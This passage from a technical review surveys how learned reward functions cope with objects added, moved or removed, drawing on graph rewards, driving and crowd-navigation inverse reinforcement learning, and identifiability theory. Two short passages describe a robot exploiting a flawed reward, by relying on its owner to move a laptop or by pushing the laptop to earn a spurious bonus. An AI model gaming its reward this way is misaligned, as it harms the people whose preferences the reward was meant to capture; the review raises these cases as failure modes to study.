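The penalty for carrying coffee near a laptop depends on a relation between two objects. Other preferences involve relations that don't include the mug. If the laptop is inside a waterproof case, for example, the person may not mind coffee nearby. A graph can represent such relations. Each object is a node, and an edge joins two objects whose relation may affect the reward. With E as the set of edges, a simple graph reward is

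R = Σ r(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over the edges (i, j) in E

The shared function r scores pairs of objects, just as h scored single objects. If every pair has an edge, four objects give six terms and ten give 45.

Karch and colleagues tested both single-object and pairwise rewards in a two-dimensional simulated world. Each scene held three objects drawn from 32 types, and the agent learned to reach goals stated in words, such as grasping a red cat. A simulated partner described what the agent had achieved, and a reward network learned to recognise success from these descriptions. The network separately estimates the probability that each object meets the goal. It then applies a logical OR, which works like a maximum, so the scene counts as a success if any object passes. A goal such as "put every cup on the tray" would need a minimum instead, because one misplaced cup would mean failure.

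In direct tests on recorded trajectories, the single-object reward recognised success better than networks that read all the objects as one long list. For the pairwise version, the researchers added goals such as grasping something that began to the right of a dog. On one-object goals, the pairwise reward had F1 scores, which penalise both missed successes and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, of 0.98 for goals used in training and 0.94 for new ones. On two-object goals, it scored 0.92 for training goals and 0.97 for new ones, but only two new goals were tested.

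The researchers also varied the number of objects from three, as in training, to ten. This tested the policy, which adds up information about the objects. It still did reasonably well on familiar goals, but its success on new goals fell quickly as objects were added. The researchers argue that the number of objects doesn't affect the reward as long as the OR works perfectly, but errors in the single-object estimates could still accumulate. If each irrelevant object had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing by mistake, the chance of a false success would be about 3 per cent with three such objects and 10 per cent with ten. The agent's state also includes how each object has changed since the start of the episode, and an object that arrived later would have no starting value to compare with.

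GraphIRL, a method from Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, learns from videos of people doing a task. A detector draws a box around each object, and a network encodes every object together with its relations to the others. The mean of these encodings, ψ, describes the scene. The reward is

r = −‖ψ − g‖² / c

where g represents the goal, as seen in the final frames of the videos, and c sets the scale.

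Kumar and colleagues varied the objects' appearance, shape, size and placement. On a real robot arm, a policy trained with the GraphIRL reward pushed a cube to its goal in 60 per cent of 15 trials, compared with 27 per cent for XIRL, an earlier reward computed from whole images, and 47 per cent for a hand-written reward. The hand-written reward did slightly better than GraphIRL on two other tasks. In simulation, replacing the graph with a network that read the objects as one list cut success at pushing from 80 to 61 per cent. These comparisons support using relations, but they measure the reward only through the policies it trained.

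Kumar and colleagues did not vary the number of objects, and GraphIRL would not easily handle such changes. Each object's description lists its distances to the others, so its length depends on the number of objects. Averaging the object encodings would cause a problem even if the descriptions had a fixed length. Suppose three objects are exactly where they should be, so that ψ = g and the reward is zero. If someone adds an irrelevant fourth object whose encoding is a distance D from g, and the other encodings stay the same, the mean moves by D/4 and the reward falls to −D²/(16c), even though the task is still finished.

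GEM, a method from Netanyahu and colleagues, handles irrelevant objects by learning a graph whose edges join the pairs of objects that matter. The reward is the mean of the pair scores over those edges. GEM starts from one demonstration and a graph that joins every pair, then proposes a change, such as deleting an edge or assuming that only the distance between two objects matters and not their direction. To test the change, it generates an arrangement that scores well under the new reward and poorly under the old one, and a person judges whether the arrangement is acceptable. GEM keeps the change only if the person accepts the arrangement.

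The researchers designed nine tasks and tested each learned reward in a new starting layout. They found the arrangement with the highest learned reward, after subtracting a penalty for moving objects, and checked whether it met the true goal. This tests the reward almost directly, because no policy had to carry out the arrangement. The reward learned from the demonstration alone failed in the new layouts. After asking a simulated person questions, GEM did much better on the eight tasks in that experiment. On the ninth task, three real people answered 30 questions each, and GEM correctly found that only the distance between two circles mattered.

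All of these changes happened at reset. If clutter such as a pencil arrived mid-task, it need not affect GEM's reward, because an object with no edges wouldn't alter the mean. But a phone would have no edges either until the robot asked about it, so this choice of edges also leaves relevant new objects out of the reward.

A graph can also change its edges as the objects move. Agnew and Domingos (2020), in *Relevance-Guided Modeling of Object Dynamics for Reinforcement Learning*, model reward as a mean over the pairs of objects that are currently touching. They learned this model from the environment's own reward, in tasks where one ball had to gather or avoid others. The approach suits those tasks because their rewards came from contact. It does not suit a preference for keeping a mug half a metre from a laptop, which requires an edge between the two objects well before they touch.

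### More objects than in training

A reward that accepts any number of objects may still be inaccurate for numbers not seen in training. The largest recent test of this problem used policies rather than rewards. Mattes and colleagues started with a policy that could place a single cube, left it unchanged, and trained a second network to adjust its inputs and outputs according to the surrounding cubes. They reasoned that the arm is most likely to hit the closest obstacle, so the second network computes scores for each surrounding cube separately and keeps the minimum of each score across the cubes. They trained it on scenes with at most nine cubes and tested it on scenes with up to thirty.

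The researchers also tried a mean and an attention-weighted mean, in which the network learns how much each cube should count. These are the average success rates for cube counts above the training range:

| Way of combining the scores | Stacks of three | Pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.64 | 0.66 |

No method was best on both tasks. All three accept any number of cubes, but their results differed greatly, so it would be unwise to choose a learned reward's combining step without testing it on larger scenes.

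In the same work, the simulator also changed the scene mid-task by instantly moving one cube to a free place on the floor every 10 or 20 seconds. With 40 seconds allowed per cube, this lowered the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. In the hardest case for building a line, with twenty cubes and about 45 disturbances per episode, success fell from 98 to 88 per cent. With only 20 seconds per cube, it fell from 98 to 47 per cent, so the robot usually needed extra time to recover. The policies could adapt because they received the current scene as input at every control step. The researchers did not add or remove cubes during an episode, and the hand-written reward used a known goal position for each cube.

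Appearing and disappearing objects are also a problem for world models, which predict what an agent will observe next. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier agents with object-based world models were not designed for such changes. Their model, STICA, divides each camera image among five slots, with no slot reserved for a particular object. In one example, a cube leaves the camera's view and the model correctly predicts its return. In another, an object moves to a different slot after a cube disappears, which does no harm because the policy does not depend on slot order.

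STICA averaged 12.38 points on eight simulated navigation tasks, compared with 10.20 for the best competing method. The environment supplied the reward, so these scores are evidence about the world model and the policy, not about learned rewards. A learned reward that used STICA's five slots would face a problem when fewer than five objects are in view, because a spare slot may represent the horizon instead. STICA's policy learns to give such slots little attention. But a reward that took the mean over all five slots would count the horizon as an object, which would shrink its penalty for carrying coffee past a laptop.

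## What have driving and crowd navigation shown about moving objects?

People and vehicles constantly arrive, leave and move around on roads and busy pavements, so researchers who learn rewards for self-driving cars or for robots that travel among pedestrians have never been able to assume a still scene. They use features that work whichever road users are present, and they need a model of how those road users will move.

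### Features that name no object

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe DriveIRL, a planner they tested on the Las Vegas Strip. It usually generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories for the car, and a network trained with maximum-entropy IRL scores each one. One of the network's inputs is the time to collision, which for a slower car straight ahead is

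time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

DriveIRL calculates the time to collision with each road user and takes the minimum, so the calculation works for any number of road users, regardless of their identity. For example, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 10 m/s, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If another car cuts in 10 m ahead at 10 m/s, the minimum drops to 2 seconds. DriveIRL also caps the value at 4 seconds, so a distant car counts the same as no car.

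Time to collision can be long even when a slow-moving car is very close to the one in front. DriveIRL therefore also uses the distance to the road user ahead, both speeds, their difference, and a flag for whether anything is within 20 m. The flag serves the same purpose as HighwayEnv's presence number. Removing time to collision and retraining the network raised the collision rate in simulation from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. Removing the distance and speed group raised it only to 0.4 per cent, but more than doubled tailgating. These figures measure the reward through the driving it produced.

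In crowds, a robot can also count the people within some radius. Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a cost from the density and velocity of nearby pedestrians. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, give their robot a list whose first slot holds whoever is currently nearest, the second slot whoever is second nearest, and so on. A constant that means "far away" fills any spare slots.

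A summary of the nearest road users leaves out everyone else. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy whose input covered only its own car and the one ahead. The policy drove cautiously everywhere, probably because it couldn't predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in.

### Motion the robot does not control

To score a path for the next few seconds, the robot has to estimate where everyone else will be. The same problem arises during learning, because maximum-entropy IRL compares the demonstration with paths the person didn't take, and the data don't show how other road users would have behaved if the person had taken those paths.

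In an invented example, a driver stays in a slow lane at 10 m/s. A car in the next lane is 20 m behind and doing 15 m/s, and the driver could have pulled out in front of it. If the learner evaluates that lane change by replaying the recorded traffic, the other car keeps its speed and hits the driver's car after 4 seconds. Staying in lane then looks like avoiding a crash, which any driver would do. If the learner instead assumes that the other car would brake at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 12.5 m and there is no crash. Staying in lane is then evidence that this driver dislikes making others brake, so the same demonstration supports different reward weights.

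Replayed traffic uses real recorded motion, but once the robot's car leaves the recorded path, the other cars drive on as if it were still there. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving planners in the same scenes with replayed traffic and with traffic that could brake for them. Under replay, 39 to 47 per cent of episodes ended in a collision, and most of these collisions were not the planner's fault. Across 656 paired episodes, reactive traffic cut the collisions that were not the planner's fault from 195 to 9. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, but this change was not statistically significant. These results are about testing policies, but a learned reward can pick up the same error. If every path slower than the demonstration ends in a rear collision, driving at exactly the demonstrator's speed will appear necessary for safety.

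A robot can predict how the people and cars around it will move. DriveIRL predicts other cars with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration so that it keeps a safe distance from the one ahead, and assumes that pedestrians keep a constant velocity. TreeIRL, which builds on DriveIRL, uses a trained prediction network. It keeps the predicted motion fixed during its search, whatever the robot's car does, which saves computing time. In a dense crowd, fixed predictions can leave the robot with no acceptable path, because they don't account for people making room. The robot then stops, which is known as the freezing robot problem.

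A learned reward can also include a prediction of how people will move. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated robot and a person approaching a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The network takes in the scene, both past paths, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal, and produces a map of rewards over a 6 m square. The robot plans a new path from an updated map every 0.2 seconds. Each map has to guide the next ten steps while the person keeps walking, so the network must build a forecast into the reward. If the robot then blocks the doorway, it is hard to tell whether the error lies in what the network learned about people's preferences or in its forecast of this person's path.

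The remaining option is to model the others as reacting to the robot. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) is an early example. It applies the maximum-entropy formula to the trajectories of the people and the robot together, to assign a probability to each combination of paths. The weights are learned from observed pedestrians or from a person steering the robot by remote control. The most likely combination includes both a forecast of the others' paths and a path for the robot, including whether to pass on the left or the right. A real robot used the method to get around an office with people in it. In a Turing test, people found the method's trajectories more human than those from other methods.

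The method assumes that everyone cooperates so that all can reach their destinations comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues say this assumption would fail in an evacuation, where people look after themselves. A robot that expects an oncoming person to step aside may leave too little room if they don't.

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) fitted linear rewards to recorded highway driving, with surrounding vehicles that react to the driver's car. Their reward also penalizes a path by how much it makes other vehicles slow down. They found that modeling these reactions and including the penalty were both critical for judging candidate paths, and that planning with the learned rewards was only as accurate as the forecasts of other vehicles' movements.

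Reactive models can be unrealistic too. *CaRL* (2025) reports that in nuPlan, a driving simulator built from real recordings, the human driver's recorded path scored 93.5 with replayed traffic but only 80.3 with IDM traffic. The score fell because the other cars no longer did what the driver had responded to. Diffusion Planner, which was trained by imitation, also dropped, from 90 to 83. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM cars with learned ones and reports more realistic and varied behaviour. Learning rewards for many interacting vehicles is also difficult. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that adversarial methods receive noisy feedback because each vehicle's behaviour depends so heavily on its neighbours.

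### Learned rewards on real roads

In driving, the closest equivalent to an object that arrives mid-task is a car that cuts in. In DriveIRL's features, the new car immediately becomes the road user ahead, so it needs no new feature of its own. Tomov and colleagues tested whether the resulting planner drives safely. They trained their scoring networks on 1,360 hours of human driving and compared four planners in simulation and on public roads in Las Vegas. The first was DriveIRL, and the second added a filter that removes apparently unsafe paths before scoring. The third used tree search with a hand-written reward and no learned scoring. The fourth, TreeIRL, used tree search to propose 100 paths and a learned reward to choose the most human-like one.

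| Test | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate in 134 difficult simulated cut-ins | 34% | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Front collision rate in 717 detailed simulations | 5% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Miles driven on public roads | 64 | 88 | 116 | 268 |
| Road miles per safety takeover | 1.4 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Road miles per uncomfortable event | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

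The two versions of DriveIRL differ only in whether they use the filter, so comparing them shows how far the learned reward can be trusted alone. Without the filter, the safety driver had to take over almost five times as often per mile. The features represented the new car, but the planner still chose paths that the filter would have removed. The fault could lie in the learned scores or in the predictions behind them. An earlier, much smaller test by Phan-Minh and colleagues had a similar result, with two takeovers for undesired behaviour without the filter and none with it.

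Adding the learned reward to tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers and made the ride more comfortable. The learned reward therefore seems most useful for choosing among paths that another method has already selected as reasonable.

The road results are limited because the safety driver decided when to take over, and the researchers later found in simulation that many of the takeovers were not needed to prevent a collision. In simulation, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so a car that cut in did not react to the planner's actions. The planners differed little in the detailed simulations but greatly on the road, so replaying recordings is a weak way to judge how well a reward works when new objects appear.

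DriveIRL's candidate paths never include the exact path the human drove, so in training it treats the closest candidate as the demonstration. That candidate may hit another car even though the human did not. DriveIRL therefore excludes such candidates. Without this exclusion, the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

### Crowds, including denser ones

Learning from comparisons avoids guessing how others would have moved, because both trajectories happened. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) learned a reward for crowd navigation from 2,000 pairs of short trajectory segments. Fixed rules chose the winner of each pair. A segment without a collision beat one with a collision, and otherwise the one with more progress towards the goal won. Time spent too close to people made the preference slightly stronger or weaker. The two segments in a pair came from different moments, so the crowds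 differed as well as the robot's behaviour, and a segment could win because a gap happened to open.

The researchers trained policies with three learning algorithms and tested each in 500 simulated cases with six pedestrians. These are the success rates:

| Reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Learned from people's comparisons | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
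| Learned from rule-based comparisons (SPLC) | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

SPLC did best with every algorithm. But success with the hand-written reward ranged from 36 to 93 per cent depending on the algorithm, so a policy's success rate is a poor measure of the reward it was trained on. The rules also give everyone the same preferences, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can learn what a particular person wants.

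Zhang and colleagues tested denser crowds, but with a policy trained on a hand-written reward. They trained it with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3 m square and tested it with up to 21. The policy reached its goal in more than 99 per cent of episodes and did so without a collision in 86 per cent, over 60 percentage points better than earlier learned methods.

A sum of penalties for being near people grows with the crowd, which can make standing still the best choice. Suppose the reward for a step forward is 0.5 minus 0.2 for each person nearby, and the reward for waiting is 0. The robot will then move past two people but not three. As part of their solution, the researchers multiply the summed penalty by a factor that falls as more people come close, so each person counts for less in a crowd. They also limit how many slots can be filled, because a slot that was always empty in training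 would introduce unfamiliar numbers when a larger crowd filled it.

The tests of DriveIRL, TreeIRL and SPLC did not separately measure the effect of denser traffic or of a type of road user absent from training. DriveIRL's time-to-collision feature would work for an unfamiliar vehicle, such as an electric scooter, as long as the self-driving car could detect it and predict its motion. But the feature doesn't include the road user's type, so it can't by itself represent a preference for leaving more room for a scooter than for a car.

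### From traffic to the kitchen table

A robot arm could use the same kind of feature for the mug, such as the mug's current distance to the nearest laptop, with a flag for whether a laptop is present. Time to collision is less suitable because it is infinite for a mug that will miss the laptop by 10 cm, even though the person wanted half a metre between them.

Combining different kinds of object is also riskier at home. DriveIRL can take a minimum over cars, cyclists and pedestrians because nobody wants to hit any of them. On a table, the distance to the nearest object would treat a laptop and a coaster alike, although the person may want a mug well away from the laptop and on top of the coaster. The robot needs separate features for different kinds of object, and which kinds matter depends on the person. Some of the simulated people in Hwang and colleagues' experiments wanted the mug close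 to the laptop.

Drivers differ too, and Huang and colleagues matched human driving better with a separate reward for each driver than with one reward for everyone. But those rewards all used the same features and differed only in the weights. A home robot may also have to find out which features to use, and one person won't provide 1,360 hours of demonstrations.

If the penalty grows with the number of objects, a robot in a crowd may have to give each person less weight, or it will never get through. A robot arm carrying coffee over a table has less reason to do this, because a second laptop doesn't make coffee near the first any less risky, and the arm can usually wait or put the mug down.

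Models of motion need the most adaptation. Cars usually keep moving predictably for a few seconds, but a laptop stays still until somebody picks it up. A constant-velocity model would predict that it never moves, so the robot has to predict what the people will do. It also has to avoid exploiting their reactions. If the owner pulls the laptop away whenever the mug comes near, a robot that predicts this reaction could plan to pass over the laptop and rely on the owner to move it. A penalty for making people move their belongings would discourage this, like the penalty for making other drivers brake. The handover itself is more like two people passing in a corridor, because the robot and the person each adjust to the other's movement.

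## Can differences between scenes show which features matter?

A home robot has to learn from behaviour which features a person cares about. Demonstrations in a single scene often can't show this, because two features may increase and decrease together on every path the demonstrator could have taken. Moving an object can make them vary independently, so the kind of change that breaks a badly built reward can also help a robot learn a good one.

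### The laptop beside the person

Suppose the mug is going to the far end of the table, and the person sits next to the direct route with the laptop beside them. A demonstrator can carry the mug straight past both or take a detour. The robot considers two hypotheses: the demonstrator wants to keep the mug away from the laptop, or away from the person. The straight path costs 1 under either hypothesis, and the detour costs 0. If the demonstrator is noisily rational, the probability of the detour is

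exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(−1)] = 0.731

under both hypotheses. The robot can watch any number of detours and still have no reason to favour one hypothesis.

Suppose somebody now moves the laptop to a corner that neither path goes near. A demonstrator who avoids only the laptop no longer has a reason to prefer the detour, so they take it with probability 0.5. A demonstrator who avoids the person still takes it with probability 0.731. Each detour the robot sees therefore multiplies the odds of "avoid the person" by 0.731/0.5, or 1.46. Starting from even odds, five detours raise the robot's belief in that hypothesis to about 0.87. Removing the laptop would have the same effect, but putting it on the detour would teach the robot more.

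| Position of the laptop | Probability of detour, "avoid the laptop" | Probability of detour, "avoid the person" | Belief in "avoid the person" after five detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the person | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.50 |
| Away from both paths | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.87 |
| On the detour | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.99 |

Five detours in a row are unusually clear evidence. Even a demonstrator who minds the person would make all five only about a fifth of the time, and each straight path in the second scene nearly halves the odds.

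The demonstrator may also want to avoid both the laptop and the person. Let a be the penalty for passing the laptop and b the penalty for passing the person. The probability of the detour depends on a + b in the first scene, on b in the second and on b − a in the third. Only the sum can be inferred from the first scene, but adding either of the others makes it possible to solve for a and b separately. If the person's chair always moves with the laptop, only the sum can be inferred even from a hundred scenes. A robot that learns to avoid the laptop when only the person matters has learned a spurious correlation, and nobody could detect the mistake from its training data.

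### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even without correlated features, one environment leaves much of the reward open. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result. Take any reward r and any function v that gives each state a number. The reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

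leads to the same behaviour, where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The robot gains v(s) now and loses the discounted value of v at the next step, so over a long task the additions come to v of the starting state whatever it does. This leaves one free number for every state.

The expected value of v(s′) depends on the transition dynamics. If a second demonstrator has the same reward but acts under different dynamics, most choices of v that cancel in the first environment no longer cancel in the second. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch had shown that two demonstrators can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned the condition for this into one that a computer can check. Their test uses a matrix built by placing I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action a and stacking the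 results, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments and I is the identity matrix. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

The condition is often easy to meet. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments that the researchers tried met it, as did two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often a random move replaced the chosen one.

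The theorem assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's exact policy, but a robot only sees a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an example in which a reward learned from limited demonstrations can fail in a new environment. It has two states and a reward for being in one of them. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and very little in the second, so the demonstrators act almost at random. Their behaviour fits the reverse of the true reward nearly as well as the true reward, even though the rank condition holds. In a third environment, where actions do control the next state, a policy trained on the reversed reward learns to leave the state that the true reward favours.

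The mug scene has the same problem if the laptop moves only a little. Suppose the move lowers the straight path's penalty from 1 to 0.98 for someone who minds the laptop. The two hypotheses now make different predictions, but the robot would need about 350 detours to reach the belief it previously reached after five.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how much two environments differ. Each environment has a set of reward changes that leave behaviour the same, and the measure uses the principal angles between these two sets. If the environments differ enough and the fitted reward explains both demonstrators' behaviour well enough, that reward will work under any transition dynamics. With a single demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes to the dynamics.

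### Does moving an object change the dynamics?

The two-demonstrator theorem applies to environments that share states, actions and reward but differ in transition dynamics. Whether scenes with a laptop in different places meet these conditions depends on how the laptop affects the arm and how the robot represents the laptop.

If the laptop blocks the arm, moving the laptop changes the dynamics, because the same action can then lead somewhere else. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) lists relocating objects and adding obstacles among the easy ways to make a new environment.

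If the arm can pass over the laptop and the state includes the laptop's position, moving the laptop before the task changes only the starting state, not the transition rule. The starting state doesn't appear in the rank condition. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines "dynamics" more broadly, to include the distribution of starting states as well as the transition rule, and mentions the initial placement of objects as something a robotics lab can easily vary. Under this definition, moving the laptop changes the dynamics.

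When the laptop's position is a constant inside a feature, moving the laptop changes the value of that feature in each state. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) allows for this in its linear version, where each task can have its own features as long as the weights stay the same and the robot knows the features. The weights must be shared because, if the reward had a separate value for every arrangement of the table, the robot could learn nothing from demonstrations with the laptop on the left about what to do when it is on the right.

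An object that the demonstrator never influences creates another ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the robot's action or the rest of the state. An example is a laptop that stays still during every demonstration. They proved that when the state includes such a variable, no number of demonstrators can identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. The learned reward could include a ten-point bonus whenever the laptop is near the table's edge, and the demonstrations would look the same because every available path would earn the bonus.

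This is harmless as long as the robot can't move the laptop either. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid in which wind pushed the agent. Demonstrations under four different wind patterns didn't identify the reward, but they were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern. But a robot arm that can push the laptop could collect the ten points by moving the laptop to the edge.

Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investments with an exogenous productivity level, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could recover it exactly. Similarly, a robot whose features include only distances from the mug can rule out a bonus for the laptop's position.

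### Choosing the next scene

A robot that can choose where to put the laptop should learn faster than one that waits for somebody to move it. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied both situations. In their model, a person has preferences θ that apply in every task, and each task adds its own known reward R. An observer can't identify θ by watching a single task.

If the robot chooses the tasks, it can run a binary search. It sets up a task in which the person can either stay in a state or move to a reference state with zero reward, and it adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The person's choice shows whether θ for that state is above or below a known threshold, which halves the remaining range. The robot can do this for all the states at once, so seven tasks are enough to bring every error below 0.01 if each value is initially known to lie between −1 and 1. In general, the number of tasks grows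 with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

Bonuses alone would not help with the laptop beside the person. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out that a robot in a fixed environment can't learn about any combination of preferences that has the same value for every available behaviour. In the first mug scene, the difference between the two costs is such a combination. A bonus for the straight path would help the robot measure a + b more precisely, but only a new layout can separate a from b.

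If the robot can't choose the tasks, their guarantee limits its mistakes. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the policy loses more than ε. Each demonstration rules out part of the remaining range of preferences, and the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1)·log(4√d / ε)

for d features. With five features and ε = 0.1 on the paper's normalised scale, that is about 270 mistakes. This is an upper limit that holds even if an adversary picks the tasks. But making few mistakes doesn't require the right reward. If the laptop always stands beside the person, a robot that avoids the wrong one will never make a mistake or receive a correction. The first mistake may come on the day somebody moves the laptop.

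Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a practical way to choose environments. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each candidate environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under that distribution, where regret is the true reward lost by acting on the wrong reward. It then selects the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest for the next demonstration. In one example, a demonstrator walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. Repeated demonstrations in the first maze would show only the nearest goal. After demonstrations in three chosen mazes, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava.

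Villin and colleagues added guarantees with a learner that first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would add the most information where that estimate is weakest. They proved that the worst regret across the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the regret may include a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. A robot that only ever sees the laptop beside the person would keep that error.

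The theory assumes a finite set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The demonstrator has to be noisily rational to a known degree, although the researchers extend the results, with an extra error, to demonstrators who depart from this. The robot also has to know the dynamics of each environment.

The researchers tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then evaluated on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100. The first column shows results for training environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree, and the second for sets in which some were much more alike than others.

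| How the learner got its demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase of taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' approach | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, copying behaviour without a reward | 15.05 | 20.01 |

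Varying the environment made more difference than actively choosing it, at least in the evenly varied set. Active choice helped most when some environments were nearly redundant. With demonstrations from just one environment, the learned reward did worse than copied behaviour, as the last two rows show. This is evidence against the idea that learned rewards automatically carry over better. These results are close to a direct test of the reward, because the environments were small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy for each learned reward.

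In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which was useful even though the task was impossible, because it showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

### Separating obstacles from goals

Some methods learn from differences between scenes without choosing the scenes. *ConTraIRL*, by Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), tries to separate a demonstrator's goal from the conditions they acted in by training one network to represent the goal and another to represent the dynamics. The goal network is trained to give similar representations to demonstrations with the same goal but different dynamics, and the dynamics network to those with the same dynamics but different goals. The reward adds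 two similarity scores, each comparing the robot's current state with the average demonstrated state at the same stage of the task. The robot can then combine a goal from one set of demonstrations with dynamics from another.

The test closest to the mug scene used a simulated robot arm that fed a person, gave them a drink or scratched an itch. The arm had to avoid a pillar, which stood in one of ten positions around the robot. The ten positions and three goals made 30 combinations. The researchers left some combinations out of training, but every position and every goal appeared in others that were included. Policies trained with the ConTraIRL reward succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts on the left-out combinations, compared with 31 per cent for the best of the three other methods in that test.

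To do this, ConTraIRL needed labels from the environment for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. It also needed a fifth of the states from one expert demonstration of each held-out combination. When Gui and colleagues reduced that share in a separate test with a simulated running robot, the normalised return fell from 0.95 with a fifth of the states to 0.53 with a tenth and 0.04 with none. The method therefore can't yet handle a new combination without part of an expert demonstration of it.

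The pillar stayed in place throughout each task, and the tests included no new pillar positions. It was also labeled in advance as part of the dynamics, whereas the mug robot has to find out whether a nearby laptop is just in the way or is something the person wants to protect.

### Asking for the reason

When nobody can change the scene, the robot can ask the person to explain a choice. ReCouPLe, a method that Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, learns from comparisons between two trajectories, each with a short reason such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ of the same length. ReCouPLe splits φ into the part that points in the direction of ψ and the part at right angles to it:

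φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training pushes the first contribution to explain the person's choice. In the stricter version, it also pushes the second contribution to be equal for the two trajectories, so features unrelated to the reason can't account for the preference. A looser version only requires the first contribution to differ more between the trajectories than the second.

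The researchers built a spurious correlation into the training data. A simulated arm had to pick up or push the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the picking task and always blue in the pushing task. The tests swapped the colours. In another experiment, the preferred trajectories for a task all had the same background colour, and the tests swapped the backgrounds. The table gives the pairwise win rate after the swap, which is the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned reward ranks the better trajectory higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

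| Learned reward | Picking up, exact state, two tasks | Picking up, camera images, two tasks | Picking up, camera images, four tasks | Pushing, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 17% | 17% | 23% |
| Comparisons from all tasks | 60% | 17% | 53% | 37% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 71% | 96% | 71% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 43% | 96% | 79% |

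These tests evaluate the reward without involving a policy. Several rewards scored far below 50 per cent, so they were following the colour. Training on all the tasks exposed the reward to both pairings of size and colour, but with two tasks this didn't help when the reward worked from camera images. The reward also received a description of the task, so it could learn to favour red for picking up and blue for pushing. Differences between tasks separate two features only if the learner has to use the same explanation in every task, which ReCouPLe's shared reason encourages.

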